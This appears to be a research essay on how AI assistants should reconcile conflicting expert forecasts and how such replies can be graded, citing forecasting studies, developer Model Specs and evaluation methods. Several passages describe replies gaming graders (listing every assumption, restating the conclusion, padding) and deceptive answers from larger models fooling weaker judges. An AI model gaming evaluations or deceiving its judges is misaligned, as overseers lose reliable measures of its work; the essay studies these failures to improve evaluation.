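Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had average Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.23. None of the prompts made the forecasts significantly more accurate than a bare request for a probability. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made them less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.03. It also made them more extreme, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the bare request.

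Conditional answers may have the same problem, because they involve a similar exercise of estimating the chance of a condition, then the chance of an outcome if the condition holds and if it doesn't. The models in that test are old, and current ones can surely multiply probabilities more reliably. Still, with little extra work, an assistant can also estimate the chance of a shortage directly and look for a mistake if the two figures are far apart.

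The greater weakness of a single number is that the user can't update it. Suppose the assistant says 55%, and next week the city learns that 45% of its first patients had caught last winter's virus. The user can't tell whether that is good or bad news. Suppose instead the assistant had said 27% with strong protection and 83% without it, and had explained what to expect among the first patients in each case. The user would now plan for something close to 83%. If the assistant also says how likely strong protection is, the user can calculate the single number from the conditional answer.

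### The case for staying neutral

An assistant may give the same advice to every city the virus reaches, so if it backs the wrong expert, it could mislead them all, whereas a human adviser would mislead one client. Suppose officials in 100 cities, each judging independently, would be right about immunity 60% of the time. About 60 cities would then prepare correctly in almost any such winter. If all 100 instead followed one assistant that is right 70% of the time, more cities would be right on average, but there would be a 30% chance that all of them were wrong at once and had no spare beds to lend each other.

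In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith worry that because Claude talks with so many people at once, pushing them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour replies that help people weigh evidence, and to avoid making everyone depend on AI or think alike. But they say Claude can still share its views and call something false.

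Most users may not want to be told what to conclude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for facts that could help them decide, such as where a candidate stood. But a vote is a more personal choice than a decision about a temporary ward, and the user with the two bed forecasts did ask for a verdict.

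A neutral summary of each report tells the user almost nothing new, because they already have both. And if the assistant mentions the unstated premise in B's forecast but not the one in A's, it isn't being neutral.

Askell and Carlsmith say that because so many people send Claude similar messages, its replies work more like policies than individual choices. They suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. If 1,000 officials asked about these two forecasts, some could open a spare ward cheaply, some would have to close a school to do it, and some would have to decide tonight, without time to survey patients. "Open the ward" would be bad advice for many of them. A conditional answer lets each official combine the same evidence with what opening a ward would involve and how soon they must decide. Surveys by the officials who have time would also expose a shared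 mistake before every city had acted on it.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on this choice, and neither asks for pure neutrality. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, but also to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They call deliberately vague or noncommittal answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice", and count them as a breach of honesty. "Both experts make good points" would be a clear example if the assistant privately put the chance of a shortage at 80%.

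In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

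The user with two bed forecasts has asked for a side, so OpenAI's rule seems to permit a verdict. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. OpenAI would have the model raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. That fits a reply that gives an estimate and leaves the decision about the ward to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A disagreement between two competent experts would be a better example than most.

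OpenAI's earlier text was more reserved. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each position and to divide its attention according to each position's acceptance and evidence. It also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. In one example, a user asked whether to buy shares in a company. In the approved reply, the assistant declined to advise and offered to set out a "bull and bear case", which is close to a two-sided summary of two forecasts. That would help an investor who hadn't heard both cases, but someone who has already read them needs to know where they disagree.

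An assistant could follow either company's rules by giving a conditional answer with its own estimate. Refusing to give any view when the user has asked for one would be harder to defend.

### Experiments with users

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult a language model. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. Without one unusual question, the superforecasting assistant did clearly better than the overconfident one.

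This is good evidence that an assistant willing to give numbers can help people forecast. It is weaker evidence that the numbers themselves helped, because the deliberately flawed assistant was useful too. The stronger models may just have given people better information and a more useful conversation.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to leading with assumptions in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They asked 204 people to judge whether divisive statements were logically valid. People who got the AI's analysis as a question spotted flawed statements more often than those who got it as an explanation or got no help. However, the AI was always right, so its questions always pointed to something real. The statements also contained everything people needed to judge them, whereas nobody can work out by reflection alone whether infection with last winter's virus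 protects against a new one.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, who researches how to explain AI decisions, proposed that decision aids should show the evidence for and against whatever options a person is considering, instead of recommending an answer. He calls this "evaluative AI". Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than those who received a recommendation, but they were slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right.

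People don't always welcome this kind of help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The 2026 house-price study of AI-assisted critical thinking found a similar trade-off. Training an assistant on users' ratings could therefore teach it to stop surfacing assumptions.

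Other evidence favours relying on the assistant's number. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that Jain cites, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person tended to make the result worse. If an assistant forecasts bed shortages better than a city official does, the official might do best to copy its number.

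But people did improve on the AI where they were the stronger partner. The official can bring in facts that the assistant doesn't have, such as what the first patients say about last winter. If the assistant asks for that particular fact, the official is more likely to add information and not just another opinion. None of these experiments compared a verdict with a conditional answer on two conflicting forecasts, so the best way to combine the two kinds of answer is still partly a guess. The results on over-reliance suggest putting the crux before the number, so that the user sees what the estimate depends on before reading it. If the user asks only for a number, the assistant should give it.

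### Cases that need a different reply

Sometimes one expert is wrong. If Expert B had dropped a zero and reported 28 beds, the assistant should open with the mistake, give the correct figure of 280, and point out that B's conclusion stands. When the evidence is against B's conclusion, a conditional answer without probabilities can be as evasive as a two-sided summary. Suppose three good antibody studies had found that last winter's virus gives no protection. "If it protects strongly, Expert B is probably right" would still be true, but it would make B's forecast sound much more likely than it is. The assistant should put the chance of strong protection at perhaps 2%, which makes a shortage about 82% likely, and say that Expert A is probably right.

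When the crux is a value, such as whether planned operations can wait, the assistant has no probability to give. It should say roughly which patients would wait if the city didn't open a ward, and ask whether that is acceptable. Jain likewise separates disputes about causes, which investigation can settle, from disputes about goals, which require the people responsible to reconsider those goals. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* similarly cautions that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a vast scale.

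An urgent decision may leave no time to check anything. Jain would block important actions while a load-bearing premise is unsettled, unless the person in charge explicitly accepts the risk and the system records it. That is sensible for a decision that can wait, but it is the wrong default if the wave is a week away, because leaving the ward closed is also a risky choice. The assistant can use the two conditional forecasts instead:

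- If the ward costs less than 27% of the harm from a shortage, open it now. The chance of a shortage is high enough even if protection is strong.
- If it costs more than 83% of that harm, leave it closed. The chance is too low even if protection is weak.
- If it costs something in between, whether protection is strong affects the decision, and checking is worthwhile if there is time.

An assumption can be load-bearing for the forecast but make no difference to the decision. Jain accounts for this by defining a load-bearing premise as one whose truth determines the action. An assistant that knows the user's costs should point out when an assumption doesn't affect the decision before it suggests surveying patients.

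Users often favour a side. Someone who would have to pay for the ward may write, "I'm fairly sure Expert B has this right, don't you think?" OpenAI's rule against telling people what they want to hear, as Constantin reports it, applies here. The assistant can check its reply by imagining that the same person had hoped for the other answer. The tone might change, but the crux and the probabilities shouldn't. The user may also ask for the best case for Expert B, perhaps to prepare for a meeting. Askell and Carlsmith don't regard writing a persuasive case on request as dishonest, since Claude and the user both know it isn't Claude's own view. The assistant can write the case and add that it thinks a shortage is more likely.

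An expert may have a stake too. Suppose Expert B works for the hospital group that would have to staff the ward. This is a reason to look more closely at the parts of B's forecast where there was little data and B had to choose a value, but it doesn't show that the true attack rate is 20%. The assistant should mention the stake and then check whether the forecast still holds when independent values replace the ones B chose.

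The assistant's developer can also have a stake in the answer. A user might ask about two forecasts of how quickly businesses will adopt AI, or whether a new law will slow adoption. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to favour Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people. When a question involves those interests, the assistant should probably also tell the user that its developer would benefit from one of the answers.

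### A reply to the hospital-bed user

To give its own estimate, the assistant needs a probability that last winter's virus protects strongly. Suppose it searches the literature and finds four pairs of related viruses in which researchers have tested whether one infection protects against the other. Only one pair showed strong protection. With so few cases, a common rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in three. The chance of a shortage is then

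1/3 × 0.27 + 2/3 × 0.83 = 0.64

The assistant could write:

> The two forecasts differ mainly over whether having had last winter's virus protects people against this one, which neither report discusses. Half of your city had it, but the town that both experts studied did not. If it protects strongly, Expert B is probably right, and the chance of running out of beds is about 27%. If it doesn't, Expert A is probably right, and the chance is about 83%. Expert B never mentions immunity, but I think that's why B expects half the town's infection rate. You could ask B to confirm this. I estimate about a 64% chance of a shortage. I found tests on four pairs of related viruses, and only one pair showed strong protection. That's weak evidence, and an immunologist may be able to improve on it. You can learn more within days by asking your first few hundred patients whether they had last winter's virus.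 If fewer than 20% did, 500 beds should be enough. If more than 44% did, a shortage is likely. In between, it depends on how many patients need a bed and how many are in hospital at the same time, which the experts also disagree about. These cut-offs lean slightly towards predicting a shortage. You may not need to wait for the patients' answers. If the ward would cost less than about a quarter of the harm a shortage would do, I'd open it now, because the risk is high enough either way. If you have to decide today, I'd open it unless it would cost more than about two thirds of that harm. How long would it take to get the ward ready?

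## Grading the behaviour without knowing who is right

A developer can often check today whether the assumption named in a reply is what separates two forecasts, without knowing which forecast is right. Nobody knows yet whether last winter's virus protects people against the new one, but a few multiplications show that Expert B's forecast of "no shortage" depends on that protection. The city will find out within weeks whether it has enough beds, but the dispute over AI catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues studied runs until 2100, which is too long for a developer to wait to learn whether an assistant handled the question well.

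Evaluators can grade a reply in several ways without knowing which expert is right. Each measures something slightly different, and a poor reply can score well on most of them.

### Re-running the forecast models

If both experts' models run as programs, an evaluator can apply the swap test to every assumption the assistant names. With 500 free beds, the assistant passes if it names the attack rate and fails if it names the hospitalisation rate.

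Immunity isn't an input to either model, so the evaluator has to add it first. Removing the immunity premise from Expert B's model gives 560 beds, and adding it to Expert A's gives 400, the same results as swapping the attack rate. Both conclusions change, so immunity passes too. But someone has to choose how to express the premise in numbers, and a careless choice can make it look more or less important than it is.

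The easiest way to beat this test is to name every disputed input, since the list is then certain to include the attack rate. The evaluator should therefore record both how many of the flipping sets the reply found and what share of the assumptions it named belong to one. A reply that names all three inputs finds the only flipping set, but only one of its three assumptions belongs to that set.

Another trick is to restate the conclusion as an assumption. "It depends on how many patients are in hospital on the busiest day" would pass any swap test, because that number is the model's output. An evaluator should accept only assumptions that someone could investigate without first knowing the answer.

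The test also needs the experts' own models. If the assistant rebuilt Expert B's model from a newspaper article and the evaluator runs the swap on that reconstruction, a pass shows only that the reply agrees with the reconstruction, which may have little to do with what B believes.

### Planted differences

An evaluator who writes the forecasts knows exactly why they differ. The method is to take one model, change an assumption so that the conclusion reverses, and write up the two versions as reports by different experts. If the versions differed in only one place, though, the assistant could find it by comparing them line by line, so the evaluator also plants differences that don't matter:

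| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 20% | 10% |
| Hospitalisation rate | 1% | 1.1% |
| Share present at the peak | 40% | 38% |
| Peak beds needed | 800 | 418 |

With 500 free beds, swapping the attack rate reverses either conclusion, while swapping the other two inputs, even together, reverses neither. The reports can include pages on the hospitalisation rate and only one mention of the attack rate, so that an assistant that picks whatever the experts discuss most will answer wrongly. In a harder version, the evaluator deletes the sentence that explains the attack rate, and the assistant has to work out the missing premise.

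Some of the pairs should have no single crux. The two forecasts might differ slightly on ten inputs, or use different definitions of "beds". Without such pairs, an assistant could score well by always confidently naming one assumption.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that some questions on the American law school admission test ask which statement a passage assumes, or which statement would refute it if true. These questions have known answers, but each is about a single argument, so they don't test whether an assistant can find what separates two arguments.

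When a language model writes the reports for planted pairs, it may describe the planted assumption in a slightly different style from the rest, and another model may learn to spot the style. Cooper and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their collection of arguments, where the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong.

Planted disagreements are also tidier than real ones, such as the largely unexplained differences between the teams in Breznau's study. An assistant that does well on planted pairs has therefore shown that it can find a crux when there is one, but users need more than that.

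### Coherence

A conditional answer contains several probabilities that must be consistent with each other. Suppose an assistant adopts Expert A's survey figures, which make a high attack rate 80% likely, and a shortage 90% likely if the attack rate is high and 20% likely if it isn't. Those figures imply that the overall chance of a shortage is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, or 76%. If the assistant instead says 60%, it fails the check, because its own figures already give a 72% chance of a high attack rate and a shortage together.

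Bets can measure how bad such an error is. Treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1, so that a bet on a shortage costs 60 cents. A trader buys that bet from the assistant and sells it two other bets on a shortage, one for 90 cents and one for 20 cents. The trader cancels and refunds the 90-cent bet if the attack rate turns out low, and the 20-cent bet if it turns out high. The trader also sells the assistant seven tenths of a bet on a high attack rate, for 56 cents.

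| Trader's profit | Attack rate high | Attack rate low |
|---|---|---|
| The three bets on a shortage | +30 cents | −40 cents |
| The bet on the attack rate | −14 cents | +56 cents |
| Total | +16 cents | +16 cents |

The trader makes 16 cents, the gap between 0.76 and 0.60, whatever happens to the city. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning no probability distribution fits them all.

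*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed using this theorem to evaluate language models, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) carried out the test. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The models answered 14 questions for each stock and date, each in a separate session. A program then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it and 81.67% to the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A dollar spread over bets on those three answers guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents.

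The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But a forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Conditional answers also link events, so they may have the same problem. Incoherence also grew when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as that they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". So a user who mentions hoping that Expert B is right may get less coherent probabilities.

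When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. An assistant that writes a whole conditional answer can calculate the total from the parts, so passing the check shows only that it can multiply and add. Evaluators can make the test harder by asking for each of the four probabilities in a separate session.

None of this requires an outcome. Andrews and Sarkar ran the same check on forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead.

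Earlier work gives a reason not to rely on one formula. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried ten checks, including the one above, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the check above on almost half of the question sets. A failure meant an error at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

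Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule that P(both events) = P(first) × P(second given first) had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the check that suits conditional answers, the correlation was 0.20 on those questions and −0.11 on questions written from news articles. Measuring the violations a second way gave 0.77 and 0.06, so the result for this check is unstable as well as often weak.

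An assistant that answers 50% to everything would satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It would fail the multiplication rule, which requires 25% for both events together. Using several checks therefore makes it harder to pass with uninformative answers. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate or pass other checks.

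ACCoRD, a 2026 benchmark, applies the idea to philosophical and other questions that may never have an agreed answer. It is part of the index described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). One of ACCoRD's 18 kinds of rule is that a model shouldn't think A and B together more likely than A alone. Others require preferences to form a consistent order. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 test items, but only the 567 that the researchers checked count towards the index. In August 2026, the best models still fell well short of perfect consistency.

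### Whether the experts recognise their own views

A crux is of little use if the assistant has misunderstood one of the experts. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which a person explains a view they reject and supporters of that view try to tell the explanation from a real supporter's. With the two bed forecasts, the evaluator could ask the assistant to defend Expert B's forecast as B would, mix that defence with others written by epidemiologists who agree with B, and see whether B's colleagues can pick it out. More simply, the evaluator could ask each expert whether they accept the assistant's account of their reasoning.

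This needs the experts or people who share their views, and it measures whether an account is faithful, not whether it is useful. Expert B would accept "B has carefully considered local conditions", which tells the user nothing. B might also reject a correct account, either because B never noticed relying on immunity or because B would be embarrassed to have left it out. The evaluator can partly avoid these problems by asking B for a forecast instead of an opinion. If B still expects 280 patients after supposing that last winter's virus gives no protection, the assistant has probably misread B's forecast.

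Forecasting tournaments have used an easier substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted each other's forecasts as well as events, which the organisers hoped would require understanding the other side. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts most accurately put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate 20% put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

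Someone can predict that Expert B will say 280 without knowing why. Anyone whose own forecast is close to the typical one can predict others well by assuming that they agree. Most superforecasters gave low figures, so people who worry less could predict those figures well this way, and their accuracy doesn't show that understanding the arguments makes people worry less.

### Scoring people against each other's judgements

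Evaluators can also ask a panel how much the disagreement would shrink if an assumption were settled. But panel members need a reason to think hard when nobody can check their answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with good records into two groups, asking each person to predict the other group's median answer, and paying more for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the right one.

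In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, only the third outcome is stable. The method therefore calls for forecasters who are known to be careful.

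A forecaster may also hold back something the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts under one of three arrangements. Those graded by reciprocal scoring did about as well as those graded against real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. Lehmann (2024), who reviews the field in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, not each other. They may have treated the superforecasters' answers as a close stand-in for the truth, so the result is weaker evidence about how the method works between two groups of equals.

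The method can also grade the choice of crux. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest scoring a question by its evidence ratio. The numerator is the difference between the panel's average forecast if the answer is yes and its average if the answer is no. The denominator is the panel's remaining disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of members' forecasts under each answer and averaged over the two, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

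Experts C and D from the earlier example show how the formula works. After a high survey result, C would put the chance of a shortage at 90% and D at 48%. After a low result, they would put it at 62% and 20%. The two averages, 69% and 41%, differ by 28 points, and the standard deviation is 21 points in both cases, so the ratio is about 1.3. Experts A and B would agree completely after either result, so their ratio is enormous. The formula therefore ranks the survey as a better crux for A and B than for C and D, as the value of discrimination did. But it ignores how likely each answer is, so it could give the highest score to an event that almost certainly won't happen.

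Peer prediction, a related family of methods, scores an answer by how well it helps predict someone else's. Lehmann gives the example of reviewers judging a paper for a journal. If the paper is good, most reviewers will probably like it, so an honest review helps predict the others. The editor can reward a review for this without knowing how good the paper is.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt this to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A judging model estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without seeing the answer under evaluation and then after reading it. The score is

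log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose the judge gives a 30% chance that another assistant will answer "immunity", then raises it to 60% after reading a detailed reply about the town and last winter's virus. If the other assistant does answer "immunity", the reply scores log₂(0.6/0.3), or 1 bit. A vague reply that leaves the estimate at 30% scores zero. Under certain assumptions about what the models believe, everyone answering honestly is a stable outcome, and no other stable outcome gives higher scores.

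Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which participants played a simple version of such a scheme repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People on a flat fee were more truthful. Simply rewarding matching answers also discourages expertise. Someone who knows that the animal in a picture is an Iberian lynx does better to label it "lynx", because others are more likely to write that. An assistant that has noticed something unusual about last winter's virus could face the same pressure to name the attack rate instead. After reviewing more than 25 such mechanisms, Lehmann finds the evidence too weak to recommend using them yet.

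### Expert ratings

Experts can also rate a reply directly, and may agree on its quality even when they disagree about the forecast. The main evidence comes from LMCA, the collection of rated arguments that Cooper and colleagues began. By August 2026 it contained 560 short texts defending a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects including philosophy and the risks of AI.

Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the position depends on the point under attack, which is close to whether that point is load-bearing. Strength is how successful the attack is. "Dead weight" is how much of the text is unrelated to criticising the position. The others are correctness, clarity, whether the argument keeps to a single issue, and an overall mark. Raters often couldn't tell a strong attack on a minor point from a weak attack on a major one, so the researchers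 compare arguments by the product of centrality and strength rather than by either score alone.

To test agreement, four to six people independently rated each of 52 arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. With the scales combined, individual raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which is encouraging for grading cruxes before the outcome is known.

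But the raters were a few colleagues, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every argument in the collection. A high score therefore means agreement with this small group of researchers, and mostly with Cooper.

According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' marks are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ACCoRD and a test of decision theory make up 20% each. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest realistic score on the index is about 91. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, and scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

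### Rubrics and language-model judges

Expert raters are slow. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for even a short argument, so developers usually have a language model grade replies using a written rubric. For example, OpenAI's procedure, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, uses 596 test prompts, each with a short rubric for what a good reply must do. People label sample replies as good or bad, and the researchers check that the rubric leads to the same verdicts. A grading model then scores each new reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass.

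A rubric for the bed forecasts could award one point for each of the following:

- The reply presents immunity as the main reason the forecasts differ.
- It gives the chance of a shortage with and without strong protection.
- It tells the user that neither report mentions immunity.
- It names no assumption that fails the swap test.

Whoever writes this rubric has to know the crux, so it works best for planted pairs or after a swap test. A general rubric such as "identifies the key assumption" can be written without knowing the crux, but it leaves the judge to decide which assumption is key.

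Model judges can get this wrong while sounding sure. One argument in LMCA is meant to derive a moral duty from two facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what she believes, and the moral claim enters through the second. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "focused, devastating". A fluent reply that names the wrong assumption behind Expert B's forecast could fool a judge in the same way. Later models score much better on the whole collection, though still below the experts' level of agreement with each other.

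Language model judges are weakest when grading models more capable than themselves. When Qiu and colleagues had them judge deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size, the judges did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction held up better, even when one model was over 100 times larger than the other. A small judge is therefore a risky choice for grading the best assistants.

A judge may also favour its own work. The grader in OpenAI's procedure was GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest of the six models it graded, with 89%. It may have deserved that score, but having a model from another developer check the grades would be safer. Evaluators can easily test for other biases by showing the judge two replies in both orders, padding a weak reply with sensible-sounding text, or rewording a reply without changing its meaning, and seeing whether the marks change.

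A judge that passes the rewording test may still be a bad judge. In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld reworded 398 LMCA critiques, measured how much each model's marks changed, and compared that with how well the model judged the originals. Less consistent models judged somewhat worse, but the correlation was only 0.38 across 32 models, leaving out one outlier. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most consistent, yet it judged arguments no better than chance in the ranking Cooper and colleagues published in 2025.

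### Three replies to the hospital-bed user

Suppose three assistants answer the user as follows:

- **Bare verdict:** "Believe Expert A. The city will run out of beds."
- **Ten caveats:** "Both forecasts depend on the attack rate, the hospitalisation rate, the share of patients present at the peak, the number of free beds, staffing, existing immunity, the weather, people's behaviour, mutations and the quality of early data."
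- **Right crux:** "The forecasts differ mainly over whether last winter's virus protects people against this one, which neither report mentions. The chance of a shortage is about 27% if it protects strongly and 83% if it doesn't. I think strong protection has a one in three chance, so I'd say 64% overall."

The table leaves out reciprocal scoring and peer prediction because they need a panel or several assistants. The case is invented, so immunity counts as a planted difference.

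| | Bare verdict | Ten caveats | Right crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named assumptions that pass the swap test | None named | 2 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Planted difference | Missed | Sixth in the list | Named first |
| Coherence | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Pass |
| Recognition by the experts | Nothing to check | Probable pass | B would have to confirm |
| Rubric | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ten caveats do best on recognition, since neither expert would object to any of them. The bare verdict gets its one rubric point for naming no irrelevant assumptions, but only because it names no assumptions. An evaluator who averaged the available marks could reward replies for saying little. It makes more sense to require a crux that passes the swap test and a set of probabilities, then use coherence and recognition to look for faults in replies that have both.

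Grading by outcome would rank the replies differently if the city did run out of beds. The bare verdict, treated as a 100% forecast, would get a perfect Brier score of 0, and the reply with the right crux would get 0.13. If there were enough beds, the scores would be 1 and 0.41. On a single question, such scores mostly reflect luck.

### When everyone shares a wrong assumption

Suppose both experts are wrong about the 500 free beds because staff sickness is about to cut the number to 250. Then even Expert B's 280 patients won't fit, so the city will have a shortage whichever expert is right about immunity.

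The reply with the right crux would still get excellent marks. Its probabilities are coherent, so no trader could make a guaranteed profit from them, and both experts could recognise their own views in it. If two panels of epidemiologists also believed the figure of 500, one might give the reply a median mark of 0.90 and the other 0.88. Each panel would predict the other's answer almost perfectly, so reciprocal scoring would reward both. The reply would even pass the swap test, because the test never changes a value that both experts share. But the user might spend a week surveying patients about last winter when the ward should already be open.

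Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between panels may come from a shared misconception. Adding raters won't help if they all read the same two reports. An evaluator can do better by re-running both models with other credible values for their shared inputs, and by asking someone with different information. For example, a ward manager who knows nothing about epidemics may be the first to say that the figure of 500 is wrong.

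Planted pairs can test whether an assistant looks for such mistakes. The evaluator puts the same false bed count in both reports and the correct count in a staffing notice that the assistant can find. A reply passes only if it corrects the count and tells the user that the city will run out of beds under either expert's forecast.

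## Training the behaviour

No published work appears to train an assistant to compare two conflicting forecasts, name the assumption that separates them, and say what follows if it holds and if it doesn't. The closest studies test models but don't train them. Reber and colleagues checked whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will differ, and Dai and colleagues scored the questions that models proposed. Other researchers have trained or tested parts of the behaviour, and a developer could combine these, but would first have to deal with the training that assistants already get.

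### Why preference training may work against it

Assistants learn much of their manner from people who compare two replies and mark the better one. Suppose raters see "Believe Expert A" beside a conditional answer about last winter's virus, and 60% of them prefer the verdict. Training can turn that mild preference into a fixed habit. In the standard theory, if training runs to its limit,

odds of a verdict after training = odds before training × (odds that a rater prefers it)^(1/β)

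Here β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and 0.1 is a common value. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. An assistant that initially gave verdicts half the time would end up giving them 98% of the time. Developers usually stop training before that limit, but the assistant still gives verdicts more often than it did before.

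Nobody seems to have measured how raters choose between those two replies, but evidence on similar choices suggests they would prefer the verdict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices. All of them scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. People seem to respond to tone similarly. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language it tested. Relying on an answer isn't the same as preferring it, but raters who can't check a forecast have little besides its tone to judge it by.

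What a reply says first also matters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, and warns that a reply's opening can have an outsized effect on which reply people choose. Some users may not read both replies carefully. If a user asks which expert is right, an assistant that opens with last winter's virus could lose votes for that alone.

An assistant's uncertainty may survive training better if it is stated in numbers ("27% if it protects, 83% if it doesn't") than in words ("it could go either way"). *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a finding that reward models give negative scores to statements with weakening words such as "perhaps". But it also cites evidence that the probabilities models state as numbers can become more accurate after preference training.

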